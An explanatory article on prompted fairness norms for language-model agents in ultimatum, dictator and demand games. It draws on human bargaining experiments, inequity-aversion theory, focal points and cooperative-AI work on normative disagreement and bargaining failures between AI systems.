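# Prompted fairness norms and social preferences in ultimatum and division games

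## The games, the human results and the kinds of prompt

A prompted fairness norm is a plain-language instruction meant to make a large language model share according to some standard of fairness. Researchers test these instructions in small bargaining games that economists first designed for human volunteers. The prompt describes the model's character and a sum of money, and the model then proposes a division or responds to another player's proposal. One aim is to learn whether a model's choices resemble people's. The research is also of practical interest because, as people hand negotiations to software agents, a shared idea of a fair split might help those agents avoid failed deals and long haggling.

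In a typical game from *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), two agents, each run by a language model, have 10 dollars to divide. One prompt describes its agent as greedy, meaning selfish and caring only about oneself, and the other describes its agent as fair, meaning willing to share equally. The greedy agent proposes a split, and the fair agent accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the greedy agent proposes again. If they don't agree within five rounds, both get nothing. Whether they agree depends on these rules as much as on the wording of the prompts.

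### Three games and their self-interested solutions

In the standard ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a sum *p* into *x* for herself and *y* for a responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. If the responder accepts, each gets the amount proposed. If he rejects, both get nothing. Yadav and colleagues added extra rounds to this game.

Economists solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. Suppose both players care only about their own money. The responder accepts any positive offer because refusing leaves him with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount. Henrich (2000) gives the example of 20 dollars in whole-dollar units, where the proposer offers 1 dollar and keeps 19. With 10 dollars she keeps 9. The extra rounds change little in theory, because the 10 dollars do not shrink with time. The last round is an ordinary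 ultimatum game, and a responder who expects 1 dollar there has no reason to hold out for more earlier. Unlike a responder in the standard game, though, he can refuse four times without losing the money.

The prediction assumes more than it seems to, because it requires the proposer to believe that the responder would not carry out a threat to refuse a low offer. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that every division of the sum can be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans from which neither player gains by departing alone. Suppose the responder plans to accept 4 dollars or more and refuse anything less. A proposer who knows this does best by offering exactly 4, and the responder could not gain by changing the plan. The same reasoning works for 2 dollars or for 7. Backward induction rules out these equilibria because a self-interested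 responder who was actually offered 3 dollars would accept them, but the solution changes if the proposer believes that he would refuse.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the second player has no say, so a self-interested dictator keeps everything. The game is useful because it removes strategic reasons to give. As Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benevolent Dictators?*, the recipient has no power over the outcome, so any gift must come from something like generosity or a concern for fairness.

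In the demand game, both players have equal power. Each claims a share without seeing the other's claim, and they receive their claims only if the two fit within the sum; otherwise both get nothing. Backward induction does not apply, since nobody moves last. If a self-interested player expects the other to claim 6 of the 10 dollars, her best reply is to claim 4, and if she expects a claim of 3, it is 7. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 10 is therefore an equilibrium, so there are eleven of these in whole dollars, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. In another equilibrium, both claim the full 10 and get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only her own claim. A self-interested player can work out her best reply to a given claim, but not which claim to expect. A fairness norm might fill this gap by making one split the obvious choice, which theorists call a focal point.

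### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first ultimatum experiment, with sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37 percent on average, and one responder rejected 1.20 marks out of 4. Falk, in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When experienced players played the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

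Later experiments gave broadly similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the sum, and the average rejection rate was 16.2 percent. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26 percent among participants in Peru to 51 percent in a small Japanese sample. Even going from the smallest stakes in the data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowered the predicted offer by less than six percentage points.

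Oosterbeek and colleagues had only each study's average, but Güth and Kocher describe the spread of behaviour. Half is the most common offer, a finding they call extremely robust. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, and the acceptance rate drops towards zero quite quickly once offers fall below 20 percent. A few responders refuse offers of more than half.

Dictators give less, about 28 percent on average in Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator games*. Einwiller and colleagues use that figure as the human benchmark for their models. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's results in 2014 and found them robust with one exception: dictators give less when they may also take money from the other player. The average therefore depends partly on the choices the experimenter offers.

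The difference between 28 and 40 percent suggests that proposers offer more partly to avoid rejection. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies with different participants, but Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the games directly in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. Outcomes differed significantly between the games when real money was at stake, and they concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers do. They also found that the ultimatum result did not replicate when players were not paid. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded hypothetical games from their data. Language models do not receive the money they play for, so the human averages are only a rough benchmark for them.

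### Preference, norm and fear of rejection

A social preference is the weight an individual player gives to what others receive, and it can stay the same regardless of what others do. A fairness norm is a rule about which division is right, and it works because players expect one another to follow it. If players stop expecting this, the norm loses its influence even though nobody's preferences have changed.

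An offer of 5 dollars out of 10 could come from any of three motives. A generous proposer may offer 5 because she would be unhappy to see the responder leave with less. A conventional proposer may lack that feeling but offer 5 because people here split evenly and the responder will think she ought to do the same. A cautious proposer may care only about money. Suppose she believes that responders always accept 5 dollars, accept 4 dollars seven times in ten and accept 2 dollars one time in five. Offering 4 earns her an average of 6 × 0.7, or 4.20 dollars, and offering 2 earns her an average of 8 × 0.2, or 1.60 dollars. Offering 5 earns her a certain 5 dollars, so she offers half. Such beliefs can be realistic. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often real responders reject offers, the most profitable offer is either an even split or around 40 percent.

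Distinguishing the three proposers' motives takes two separate changes to the game, and many experiments make only one. If the responder loses the veto, the cautious proposer keeps all 10 dollars, while the generous one still gives 5. If the veto remains but both players learn that proposers in this group ordinarily keep 7 and that responders don't mind, the conventional proposer offers only 3. The cautious proposer also offers 3, because he no longer fears a refusal, while the generous one still offers 5.

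Some human evidence points to norms. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided. Offers and the probability of rejection both rose, although the information did not change the amount of money at stake. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equity, and they treat the result as evidence against theories in which people dislike income gaps between themselves and those they compare themselves with. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for their position as responders did, and offers clustered near a third of the sum, with hardly any even splits. People seem to consider an even split right when nobody has earned the money, but a different division right once the players have paid for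 their roles. A fixed taste for equal payoffs would not predict that change.

### The kinds of prompt

Experimenters can prompt a model to play fairly or greedily in several ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for each of four traits in a dictator game. Their paper, *IDEEA*, is mainly about altering a model's internal activity. One prompt names a type of person, and the other adds how that person decides. Yadav and colleagues define each of their characters in a sentence. Araujo and Uhlig, who study unprompted play, mention studies by Kitadai and colleagues that built personas from gender, age and personality. The table lists these approaches alongside a numerical weight. Its first and third examples use Wang and colleagues' wording, and its second uses Yadav and colleagues'; the last two are illustrations.

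| Kind of prompt | Example | What remains for the model to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Persona adjective | "Imagine that you are an equality-minded person." | What such a person does with money |
| Definition of a character | "A fair person is someone who is willing to share equally." | How much to give up for the sake of equality |
| Decision rule | "Imagine that you prioritize minimizing the payoff gap between players." | Arithmetic |
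| Numerical weight | Count each dollar the other player gets as half a dollar to you. | Which division has the highest weighted total |
| Demographic profile | You are a 52-year-old nurse from Osaka. | Whether any of this bears on sharing |

The numerical weight is the most exact of these and has the most surprising consequences. A dictator who values the other player's dollar at 50 cents loses a dollar and gains only 50 cents in value for each dollar she gives, so she keeps everything. With any weight above one, she gives everything away. No fixed weight makes an even split her single best choice. The weight does not produce rejections either. A responder with a weight of one half would accept an offer of nothing, because the proposer's 10 dollars are worth 5 to him and a refusal is worth zero. A formula that produces even splits and angry refusals has to include a dislike of unequal payoffs,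 which economists call inequity aversion.

For comparison, experimenters also need a prompt that doesn't assign the model a character. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, state the sum and the rules and ask the model how much it proposes and why. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of one dictator instruction so that an effect of wording would not be mistaken for a preference. A neutral prompt is usually not the model's only input, because commercial models tend to run under a system prompt, a standing text that comes before the user's own. The default system prompt in Einwiller and colleagues' experiments described the model as a helpful assistant.

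### Obedience and preference

The closer a prompt comes to naming the division, the less the offer shows beyond compliance. An agent told that it is fair and that fair people share equally is following its instructions when it offers 5 dollars out of 10. Yadav and colleagues score a fair proposer by how far her offer is from exactly half, so the prompt and the measure nearly coincide. Their agents also choose a strategy from a labelled menu that includes proposing fairly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their design. Their decision-rule prompts reveal the criteria by which they judge the choices, and they treat the scores as an artificial upper bound.

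Obedience still matters, because someone who sends an agent to bargain may only want it to split evenly on request, and it would be useful to know if it failed to. Some prompts also contain conflicting instructions. Yadav and colleagues tell every proposer, including the one prompted to be selfless, that the goal is to maximise its own share, so a selfless agent that keeps most of the money may be following that instruction.

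Preference, or at least judgement, matters more when the prompt's wording doesn't settle what to do. "Willing to share equally" nearly dictates a proposer's offer, but a responder offered 4 dollars out of 10 must still decide whether to give up the 4 dollars for equality. Under the decision rule in the table, which is to minimise the gap between payoffs, the responder must reject the offer, because accepting leaves a gap of 2 dollars and rejecting leaves none. The responder must reject an offer of 6 dollars for the same reason. Another of Wang and colleagues' rules, to maximise the total payoff, has the responder accept any offer. In the demand game, that rule ranks all the exact splits equally, so it doesn't help a player choose among them.

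All five examples in the table describe the player, and none mentions what the other player expects. By the distinction drawn above, they supply something closer to a social preference than to a norm. Yadav and colleagues also instruct both agents to keep their beliefs private, so two fair agents share a disposition but neither is told that the other has it. A prompt closer to a norm would be "Players in this group split evenly and expect the same of one another." Leaving out this expectation may do little harm in the ultimatum game, because a fair responder sees the even offer before answering it. It matters more in the demand game, where two fair agents that each expected a greedy claim of 7 dollars from the other might both ask for 3 and leave 4 unclaimed.

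## What theory says a shared fairness norm can and cannot do

The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. A player's utility, the quantity she tries to make as large as possible, is her own money minus a penalty for any gap between the two payoffs. For a player who receives *x* while the other receives *y*, it is

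*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight α applies when a player has less than the other player, and β applies when she has more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between zero and one, and that α is at least as large as β because people mind being behind more than being ahead. For a selfish player, both weights are zero. From these weights we can work out what a player will offer and accept, and so how far a taste for equality leads to agreement without any shared norm.

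### A taste for equality in the ultimatum game

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share *s*. If *s* is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to him. Refusing is worth zero, since both players get nothing and there is no gap. He therefore accepts if

*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

This is his minimum acceptable offer. It is zero for a selfish responder, 25 percent when α is 0.5 and a third when α is 1. The minimum stays below one half however large α becomes. If *s* is above one half, the responder is ahead by 2*s* − 1 and accepting is worth *s* − β(2*s* − 1). This is positive whenever β is below one, so he accepts.

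A proposer who offers *s* keeps 1 − *s*, and while she is ahead her utility is (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*). Each cent she gives up narrows the gap by two cents, so offering more raises her utility if β exceeds one half. In that case, a proposer who is certain of acceptance offers exactly half. If β is below one half, she offers as little as the responder will accept. No proposer offers more than half, because she would lose money and fall behind.

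If the proposer knows the responder's α, every game ends in agreement. Rejections happen because she has to guess it. Suppose a proposer with a β of 0.2 expects to meet a responder with an α of 0.5, so she offers 25 percent. But the responder has an α of 2 and rejects anything below 40 percent. Both get nothing, although both dislike inequality and would have preferred a split of 55 to 45 to no deal.

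Fehr and Schmidt suggest a mix of responders that roughly fits the human results: 30 percent with an α of zero, 30 percent with 0.5, 30 percent with 1 and 10 percent with 4. If a selfish proposer offers this population a third of the sum, nine in ten responders accept and she earns 0.60 on average. Offering four ninths would make acceptance certain but earn her only 0.56. On these numbers, she does better to offer a third, even though she gets nothing one time in ten. She would need better information, or a rule that everyone followed, to avoid those rejections.

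The formula predicts that people in the dictator game give either half or nothing, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that about 60 percent of the dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment gave something in between. They suggest a penalty that grows more than proportionally with the gap between payoffs. A more important limitation for fairness norms is that the formula measures every payoff against an equal one. Fehr and Schmidt justify this by noting that strangers in the laboratory enter as equals and receive their roles at random. Once players have paid for their roles, as in the auction experiment by Güth and Tietz, equality may no longer be the right comparison. The formula therefore assumes which division is fair, and it gives no guidance to two players who disagree about that.

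### Why concern for the other player is not enough

In the demand game, a taste for equality does even less to settle the division. For selfish players every exact division is an equilibrium, and inequity aversion removes only the most unequal ones. When the sum is 100 dollars, a player who is due 30 will prefer to overclaim and wipe out both payoffs if 30 is less than her minimum acceptable share. If both players have an α of 2, the exact divisions from 40–60 to 60–40 remain equilibria. There are 21 of these in whole dollars, and the players still have to guess which one they are in.

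Greater generosity doesn't help. Suppose two selfless players, who each care only about what the other receives, both claim 30 of the 100 dollars. Each gets 30, and 40 go unclaimed. Neither has a reason to claim more, because a higher claim would add nothing to the other player's payoff and might push the total claimed above 100. The safest claim for such a player is zero. If both claim zero, they both get nothing, as do two greedy players who each claim the full 100.

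They do no better by taking turns. One offers the other 70 of the 100 dollars. The other thinks it wrong to take the larger share, refuses and offers 70 in return. If both keep doing this, they never agree, and under a five-round limit like the one in Yadav and colleagues' game, both leave with nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules out this exchange because no proposer in it offers more than half. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below one because a player with a β of one would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they consider very implausible. Such a player is implausible among people, but an experimenter can describe one to a language model in a sentence, so the failure deserves more attention with prompted agents than it has received with human volunteers. Two selfless agents would both accept 50–50 if their instructions told them to look for it, but their concern for each other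 gives them no reason to name that division.

### Focal points and norms

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that players can often agree without communicating by using some detail of the situation that both of them notice (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, 2020). For example, two army commanders who want territory but not a battle might both halt at a river. Each sees the river and knows that the other sees it too. One commander may end up with the poorer land, but he still does best to stop there because the other expects him to.

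In the demand game, the even split can serve as a focal point. Of the 101 ways to divide 100 dollars exactly in whole dollars, it is the only one that treats the players alike. Even two selfish players will each claim 50 if both find that split obvious, because 50 is the best reply to a claim of 50.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when players can talk, provided there is a fixed deadline. Just before the deadline, there is no time for a reply, so each player has to guess which division the other expects. If both know in advance what they would guess, neither has much reason to accept less than that division would give them.

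It is hard to show that people choose an even split because it is focal. Isoni and colleagues point out that players may instead dislike unequal payoffs or fear breaking a social rule. Experimenters therefore often label the options, since few people prefer one label to another. Researchers have since also tested focal points with language models.

Some game theorists see fairness norms as ways to choose among equilibria. Binmore (2006) argues in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that such norms evolved because our prehuman ancestors' repeated dealings had infinitely many efficient equilibria, and groups needed a way to settle on one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, attribute a similar view to the economist H. Peyton Young.

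Binmore (2010), in *Social norms or social preferences?*, contrasts this account with formulas like Fehr and Schmidt's. He considers the experimental claims for such formulas premature at best, and thinks that norms evolved for games that economists seldom study in laboratories. On this reading, a responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 from a stranger may be following a habit that is useful among people who meet again. Lahno, in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveys accounts of this kind and finds that theories built only on rational choice cannot fully explain why a norm motivates people. Selection explains why players converge on one division, but not why a person would give up money to punish a departure from it when nobody will remember.

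A norm can guide players in the demand game only if each is fairly confident that the other will follow it. Suppose a selfish player believes that the other will follow an equal-split norm and claim 50 with probability *p*, and will otherwise claim 70. She earns 50*p* on average if she claims 50 and 30 for certain if she claims 30, so following the norm earns her more only if *p* is above 0.6.

### Fair players with different rules

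The even split is an easy focal point because the players' positions are identical. Stastny and colleagues study games where the positions differ. Their central example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people choose a concert without consulting each other and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and moving from one to the other helps one player and hurts the other.

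Stastny and colleagues compare the matches using welfare functions, which score an outcome from both players' payoffs. They require a welfare function to be impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap names. Three functions that meet this requirement each give a different answer.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
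| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A fair coin decides for both (averages) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A player who maximises the total payoff chooses Bach, while one who maximises the smaller payoff chooses Stravinsky. A player who maximises the product of the expected payoffs, which is John Nash's bargaining solution, wants both players to follow a coin toss that they can both see. If player 1 maximises the total and player 2 maximises the smaller payoff, they go to different concerts and get nothing, even though neither is greedy and each could defend her choice to an impartial judge. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

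Impartiality excludes some outcomes. If the two matches paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would favour the second, which has a lower total, a larger gap and a smaller payoff for the worse-off player. In symmetric games, where the players could swap places without changing anything, a fair coin satisfies every impartial rule. Most of the difficulty arises in asymmetric games, and everyday prompts don't resolve it. Suppose two agents must "share equally" 100 chips that are worth 4 cents each to one agent and 1 cent each to the other. Read literally, the instruction can mean 50 chips each, or it can mean equal money, which requires 20 chips for the first agent and 80 for the second. Economists have run experiments in which people face a similar choice between competing norms.

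Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into this problem. They trained pairs of agents by trial and error, then matched agents from separate training runs, much as if two companies had built their negotiators independently. Some agents used LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner who appears to cheat.

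In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the repeated concert game and an asymmetric coin game, they did slightly worse with partners that followed the same welfare function and much worse with partners that followed a different one. The LOLA agents were not given a welfare function, but in the concert game, different LOLA runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to meet. Normative disagreement can therefore arise even when no designer has chosen a norm.

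The asymmetric coin game shows how harmful such a clash can be. Two agents move around a grid, collecting some coins alone and others only by arriving together. One agent gains more from the joint coins. Always collecting the joint coins yields the highest total payoff, but an inequality-averse rule sometimes lets the agent who gains less take a coin alone.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best result under either rule. Two total-maximising agents scored 0.82. With a total-maximising agent in the first role and an inequality-averse agent in the second, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, it was 0.92. Presumably the mismatch lowers the score only when the agent who gains less claims compensation and its partner doesn't recognise the claim. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents mistook some moves made under another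 fair rule for cheating and punished them.

Their remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow more than one norm. The agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent draws again from its list. If the partner is actually cheating, the agent punishes it. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the second agent accepted either rule and to 0.91 when the first did. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no welfare function in common.

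These were small agents that knew each other's payoffs and could not talk. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness, and two of them can discuss which rule to use. They are therefore less likely to miss the disagreement entirely, but this doesn't determine which one should give way.

### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent tends to give way to a less flexible one. Stastny and colleagues describe an agent that accepts either the total-maximising rule or the inequality-averse one. When it meets an agent that accepts only the inequality-averse rule, they always end up with that rule. An agent's owner can therefore gain by making it accept fewer rules, but if both owners do this, the agents may no longer have an acceptable rule in common.

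The concert game shows that the conflict is built into the payoffs. Suppose player 2 has a policy that belongs to the Stravinsky equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 2 per round. Player 1 cannot average more than 2 against that policy, because otherwise she would switch to a policy that earned her more, and it would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot average more than 1 against a policy that belongs to the Bach equilibrium. If player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 insists on Stravinsky, they therefore get at most 2 and 1, which is worse than either concert. A policy that does better against stubborn partners cannot belong to an equilibrium, so other players can exploit it.

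The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a way to soften this conflict in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair deal. In his example, an agent considers payoffs of 12 each fair, and both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. The agent should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other, since accepting would reward the other for a self-serving idea of fairness. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because both sides then lose something compared with the fair deal, but much less than if they had failed to agree.

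In an ultimatum game, a responder can apply this principle by refusing some of the time. Suppose he considers half of 100 dollars fair and receives an offer of 40. If he accepts such offers 80 percent of the time, the proposer expects 48 dollars, slightly less than the 50 she would get by offering half. The responder expects 32. A selfish proposer who knows this policy therefore offers half. A proposer who sincerely believes 60–40 is fair can still offer it and reach a deal four times out of five.

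Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that each agent already has an idea of the fair result. It limits the losses from disagreement but doesn't determine whose idea is right. A commenter, Stuart, proposed a less wasteful version in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. If one player thinks 50–50 is fair and the other wants $60 for herself, the first gets $40, the second gets $50, and only $10 is wasted. Another commenter objected that under this scheme a player loses nothing by assigning the other a small share. Yudkowsky's proposal discourages this by imposing an extra loss on a player who does it.

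### Should developers agree on bargaining norms in advance?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, argues that developers could agree on a norm beforehand if their independently built agents may otherwise follow incompatible ones. Torges has in mind systems powerful enough to fight wars over territory or resources, but the reasoning also applies to software agents haggling over a price.

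The argument begins with the claim that several such systems will exist and that failed bargains between them could be disastrous. Making each system faithful to its developer would not remove the danger. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe.

Better negotiating skill wouldn't remove it either, according to Torges, because reasonable rules conflict and intelligence alone doesn't determine which one to use. Even an intelligent responder might refuse an unfair offer when refusal meant war, Torges argues, because it could be bound to refuse. It might have learned to do so in training, copied the habit from people, or received the commitment from developers who wanted to protect it from exploitation. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton,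 2020) describes the resulting danger as a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself first. A system that accepted every offer would avoid deadlock, but Torges doubts that any developer would release something so easy to exploit.

Separate development makes a mismatch more likely, since a system learns to reach agreement with the partners it meets in training. Torges compares this to human ultimatum games, where average offers usually fall between 42 and 48 percent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. This shows that upbringing affects offers, but not that people from different societies fail to agree. Torges considers the evidence for such failures weak because distrust of strangers could explain it. Torges also accepts that systems might turn out compatible because developers build them in similar ways,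 but notes that identical training can still produce incompatible rules, as it did with the LOLA agents.

Torges argues that systems trying to agree on a common fairness rule when they meet would face a regress. Any rule for choosing between fairness rules will favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over that rule too. This shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that failure is likely. A rule that both sides found obvious would stop the regress at any level, and Torges concedes that many systems may be reasonable enough to find one by discussion. But training may not favour that kind of reasonableness, or may fix a system's preferences before the discussion starts.

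The last step in the argument is that today's developers are better placed to agree on a norm because they can't easily tell which one will benefit their own system, but they can tell that conflict would be bad for everyone. That makes their problem more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. The assumption that developers don't know which norm would benefit them seems sound for a general norm but weaker for particular markets, since a company that builds agents for buyers already knows it would like a norm that favours buyers.

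Torges also admits that developers may be playing a game of Bach or Stravinsky with one another. If one moves first, the others do best to follow. If they choose at the same time, they may fail to coordinate, and if they expect to choose repeatedly, each may hold out for the option it prefers. In this simple model, agreement is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead.

Developers who wanted to coordinate could build one system together or make separate systems compatible. Torges's examples of compatibility include a common welfare function and common written guidelines for systems that take instructions in natural language. Such guidelines would amount to a prompted fairness norm shared across companies. They would also give each agent reason to expect that the others follow the norm, which a prompt given to a single agent does not.

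In more recent work from the same centre, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever its original strategy, without requiring agreement about fairness. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done, so their demands clash. The systems could have committed in advance to a fallback that takes effect only after a clash. One version would leave each side no worse off than if it had given in, which here means each would get at least 40 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a February workshop on how AI companies might make such arrangements more likely.

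A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't figure this out themselves. DiGiovanni expects that they probably will, but fears that they or their overseers may first make commitments that rule it out. An agent that expects the fallback to limit its losses may also demand 80 percent instead of 60, and if both agents do this, each would get only 20 percent by giving in. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage their counterparts to demand more.

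## Human experiments on fairness norms and disagreement

Two people in identical positions almost always split money equally. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen seated ten pairs of undergraduates at a table and asked each pair to divide a dollar, with nothing for either player if they failed to agree. All ten pairs settled on 50 cents each. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, also describe two variations. In one, a rule capped one player's share at 60 cents. The other player could have used the cap to argue for a larger share, but all ten pairs again chose 50 cents each.

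In the other variation, ten pairs divided 60 poker chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs agreed to split the money equally, although splitting the chips equally was also a fair rule. The player whose chips were worth 1 cent got 40 chips and the other got 20, so each earned 40 cents.

All thirty attempts ended in agreement, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in ten. The students also sat across a table from each other, with about a dollar at stake. In later experiments with anonymous players, agreement was less uniform.

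### Equal chances or equal money

In 1979, Roth and Malouf had players bargain by typed messages from separate computer terminals. The players divided lottery tickets instead of money, and each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. The tickets made it easier to test John Nash's bargaining theory, which depends on how much each player values an outcome. Experimenters can't easily observe how much a person values an extra dollar, but if a player can win only one prize or nothing, her chance of winning measures how good the deal is for her.

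On this measure, Nash's solution is 50 tickets each, regardless of the prizes and what the players know about them. When both prizes were $1, this was also the obvious fair split. In another game, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Splitting the tickets equally gave them the same chance of winning, while giving 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other gave them the same average winnings, about 94 cents each.

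In eight pairs, each player knew only his or her own prize, and these pairs divided the tickets almost equally in both games. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes. When the prizes differed, the player with the smaller prize in these pairs got an average of 35 more tickets than the other, roughly a 67–33 split, though the results varied widely between pairs. Only players who could compare the prizes could aim for equal money, and they didn't do so consistently.

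Roth and Malouf repeated the experiment with chips. In the unequal conditions, each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly divided the chips equally, even in games where giving one player an extra chip meant taking two from the other. When players knew both values and the values were unequal, 37 of the 41 agreements that left nothing unclaimed were between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

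These games did not end in disagreement significantly more often than the rest, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that rival norms cause deadlock. Only 7 of the 184 games in the whole experiment ended without agreement, and neither the players' information nor the value of their chips significantly affected that number. With so few failures, however, the test could have detected only a large effect.

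### When players are unsure what the other knows

*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effect of knowing the prizes from the effect of knowing what the other player knew. One player could win 20 dollars and the other 5. Equal chances of winning again meant 50 tickets each, while equal average winnings of 4 dollars required 80 tickets for the 5-dollar player and 20 for the other.

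All players knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied who also knew the other's. In half the conditions, the shared instructions made it clear to both players who had this information. In the other half, players learned only that their opponent might or might not have it. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of games that ended in disagreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other knew | Players did not know what the other knew |
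|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the 20-dollar player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the 5-dollar player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

When neither player knew both prizes, equal chances of winning were the only standard they could both apply. When both players knew both prizes, they could also apply a standard of equal money. Adding this second norm raised the share of failed negotiations only from 14 to 17 percent when each player knew that the other had the information, but from 8 to 26 percent when they were unsure whether the other had it.

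Disagreement was most common when only the 5-dollar player knew both prizes and his opponent didn't know that he did. A likely reason is that the 5-dollar player felt entitled to far more than half the tickets, while his opponent could not tell an honest appeal to fairness from a bluff. The terms of the agreements also depended mainly on whether the 5-dollar player knew both prizes. He gained from equal expected winnings, so he had reason to bring up the idea.

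### Focal points when payoffs are unequal

Isoni and colleagues note that when the total payoff varies, the largest total may be a focal point as well as equality. Roth and Malouf report two games in which equality conflicted with the largest total. Both players had a large prize of 10 dollars and a small one of 5. In one game, the first player could have up to a 60 percent chance of the large prize and the second up to 30 percent. Equal chances would have meant 30 percent each, wasting half of the first player's possible chance. The players agreed on 60 and 30 in 17 of 19 plays, and none ended in disagreement.

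In the other game, the players' chances could add up to no more than 90 percent, and the second player could have at most 40. The most equal division that wasted nothing was 50 and 40. Players chose it in 10 of 19 games, but 4 games ended in disagreement. The first player could gain by asking for more than 50, because whatever the second player gave up could go to the first. In the game without disagreements, neither player could gain from the other's loss.

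Focal points that depend only on labels are more fragile. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of people to choose between labelled options without communicating, and paid them only if their choices matched. Pairs often matched on a prominent label when both players earned the same amount. When the payoffs differed even slightly, so that each player preferred a different match, the label lost much of its effect.

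Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (2013). Their players claimed valuable objects laid out on a screen, and could avoid conflicting claims by each taking the objects nearer to their own side. The layout still helped players coordinate when it gave them unequal shares. Unequal payoffs therefore weaken a focal point but don't always destroy it, and its effect depends largely on how strongly the situation suggests who should get what.

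### Fairness judgements that favour oneself

A player who has to choose between two fair rules may sincerely prefer the one that pays her more. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a simple example from an experiment by Messick and Sentis. Participants were told that one person had worked 7 hours for $25, and said how much someone who had worked 10 hours should get. Those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker asked for $35.24 on average, close to equal hourly pay. Those who imagined the other person in that role suggested $30.29, which is closer to equal total pay.

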